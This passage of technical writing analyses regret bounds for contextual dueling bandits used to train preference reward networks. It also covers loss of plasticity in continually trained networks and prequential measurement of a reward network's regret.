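Other work on duels covers parts of the problem:

- Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use an offline classification oracle. Saha and Krishnamurthy describe the regret of that approach as growing roughly as T^(2/3), under a weaker definition of regret.
- Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, need only about log T updates, but their duels have no contexts and one answer must beat all the others.
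- *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) reduces the number of comparisons a learner requests, but still assumes an online regression oracle.

A weaker guarantee for duels needs only one fit. The learner shows n random pairs, fits the preferences by least squares, and from then on draws both answers from an equilibrium of the predicted game. No reply beats this equilibrium on average under the predicted preferences, so a reply can beat it under the true preferences only because of prediction errors. If the average squared error on random pairs is e², the best reply's expected margin under the true preferences is at most K·e.

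With ten answers and a squared error of 100/n, the best n for a million rounds is about 136,000, which gives a regret of at most 0.41 per round. For 100 million rounds, this bound falls to 0.09. With an online oracle whose total excess loss is 100, the bounds would be 0.07 for a million rounds and 0.007 for 100 million.

The known bound is worse for refitting after every duel than for refitting less often. Foster, Han and colleagues show that with independent contexts and K actions, successive offline fits have an online error of at most order √(K·T·β·log T). They also prove that, in general, the error must grow as √(T·β). If the K² pairs count as actions, substituting the upper bound into the dueling theorem gives regret of order K·T^(3/4)·(β·log T)^(1/4). For ten answers and β = 100, the average regret bound is about 0.66 per round after 100 million rounds, ignoring constants.

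### What happens to networks trained on changing data

According to *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), the online oracle may in practice be a neural network trained by online gradient descent. Such a network has to keep learning for as long as the system runs, but experiments show that a network's ability to learn can decline.

Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two classes of photographs apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. They prevented the decline by continually giving new random weights to a small share of little-used units. Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, traced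 the problem to several separate mechanisms. They found that combining weight decay with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer, was highly effective against it. Naive continual training can therefore reduce a network's ability to learn new tasks, but gradient descent does not make this loss inevitable.

These tests are harsher than preference learning in one respect, because each new task changes what the network has to predict. In a dueling system under realizability, the right prediction for a given pair stays the same and only the mix of pairs changes. In a case closer to the dueling system, Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. The classifier fitted the training data as well as a network trained on everything from the start, but it was less accurate on new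 images. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second stage removed most of the difference.

A schedule like FALCON's avoids the problem by making it practical to retrain from the original weights. If a developer does this each time the dataset doubles, with one pass over the data per fit, training processes about a million examples over a million rounds. Retraining after every comparison would bring the total to about 500 billion. A reward network built on a language model can restart from the pretrained weights, so it keeps what it learned in pretraining.

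Experiments with online preference training have been too short to settle whether large reward networks lose plasticity. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward network at most about 310 times. They prevented the late decline seen in earlier online methods by changing only how the policy learned, which suggests that the reward network was not the main cause.

### Measuring the regret of a run

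A developer can estimate the oracle's regret from losses recorded while the system runs. Before the network trains on each comparison, the program records its prediction and loss. At the end, the developer looks for the single model with the lowest total loss on the whole sequence of comparisons and subtracts that loss from the network's recorded total. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. It tests the network on exactly the pairs that the system showed in response to the network's predictions, unlike a test on a fixed dataset.

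The measured regret is only an estimate, because gradient descent also has to find the best model in hindsight. If it finds a model whose total loss is higher than the best model's by s, the measured regret is too low by s. Several training runs from different starting weights can reduce this error, but the developer can't tell how much remains. Low measured regret may therefore mean that gradient descent found poor models both during the run and in hindsight.

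A very flexible hindsight model causes the opposite problem. Suppose the better answer wins 75% of the time and every pair is new. A perfect predictor has an average squared loss of 0.75, while a large network trained in hindsight can memorize every outcome and reach zero loss. After a million rounds, the perfect predictor would have a measured regret of 750,000, and the dueling bound would guarantee nothing. Against a linear hindsight model with 1,000 weights, its regret would be about 750. So for large networks, regret against the best function in the class is a poor measure of how close the predictions are to the truth.

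Published measurements of this kind come mainly from data compression. If a network predicts each label before training on it, its total log loss equals the length of a code for the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, retrained image classifiers as the data accumulated. They encoded the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits in about 4 kilobits, compared with 199 for a code that treats all ten digits as equally likely. For the labels of the 50,000 color photographs in CIFAR-10, they needed about 45 kilobits instead of 166. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, obtained shorter codes by updating networks continually and replaying earlier examples.

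These results show that ordinary networks can predict well early in a sequence, but their log loss was still far from negligible. In the natural-log units used for reward networks, it averaged about 0.05 per image for the digits and 0.63 for the photographs. A network chosen in hindsight could fit almost all of these labels, so nearly all of this loss counts as regret. The images also came from fixed datasets with reliable labels, not from a system that used the network to choose its next example.

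Collecting two independent judgments per pair, as described earlier, makes the hindsight model unnecessary for preferences. During a run, a second person judges a random sample of the pairs shown, and the program uses the network's prediction from before it trained on each pair. With about 56,000 sampled pairs, the standard error is roughly 0.003, but for ten answers, an oracle error of that size alone can add as much as 0.39 per round to the regret bound. A test of this size can detect a network that has fallen well behind its data, but it can't confirm that the network is accurate enough for a strong guarantee.
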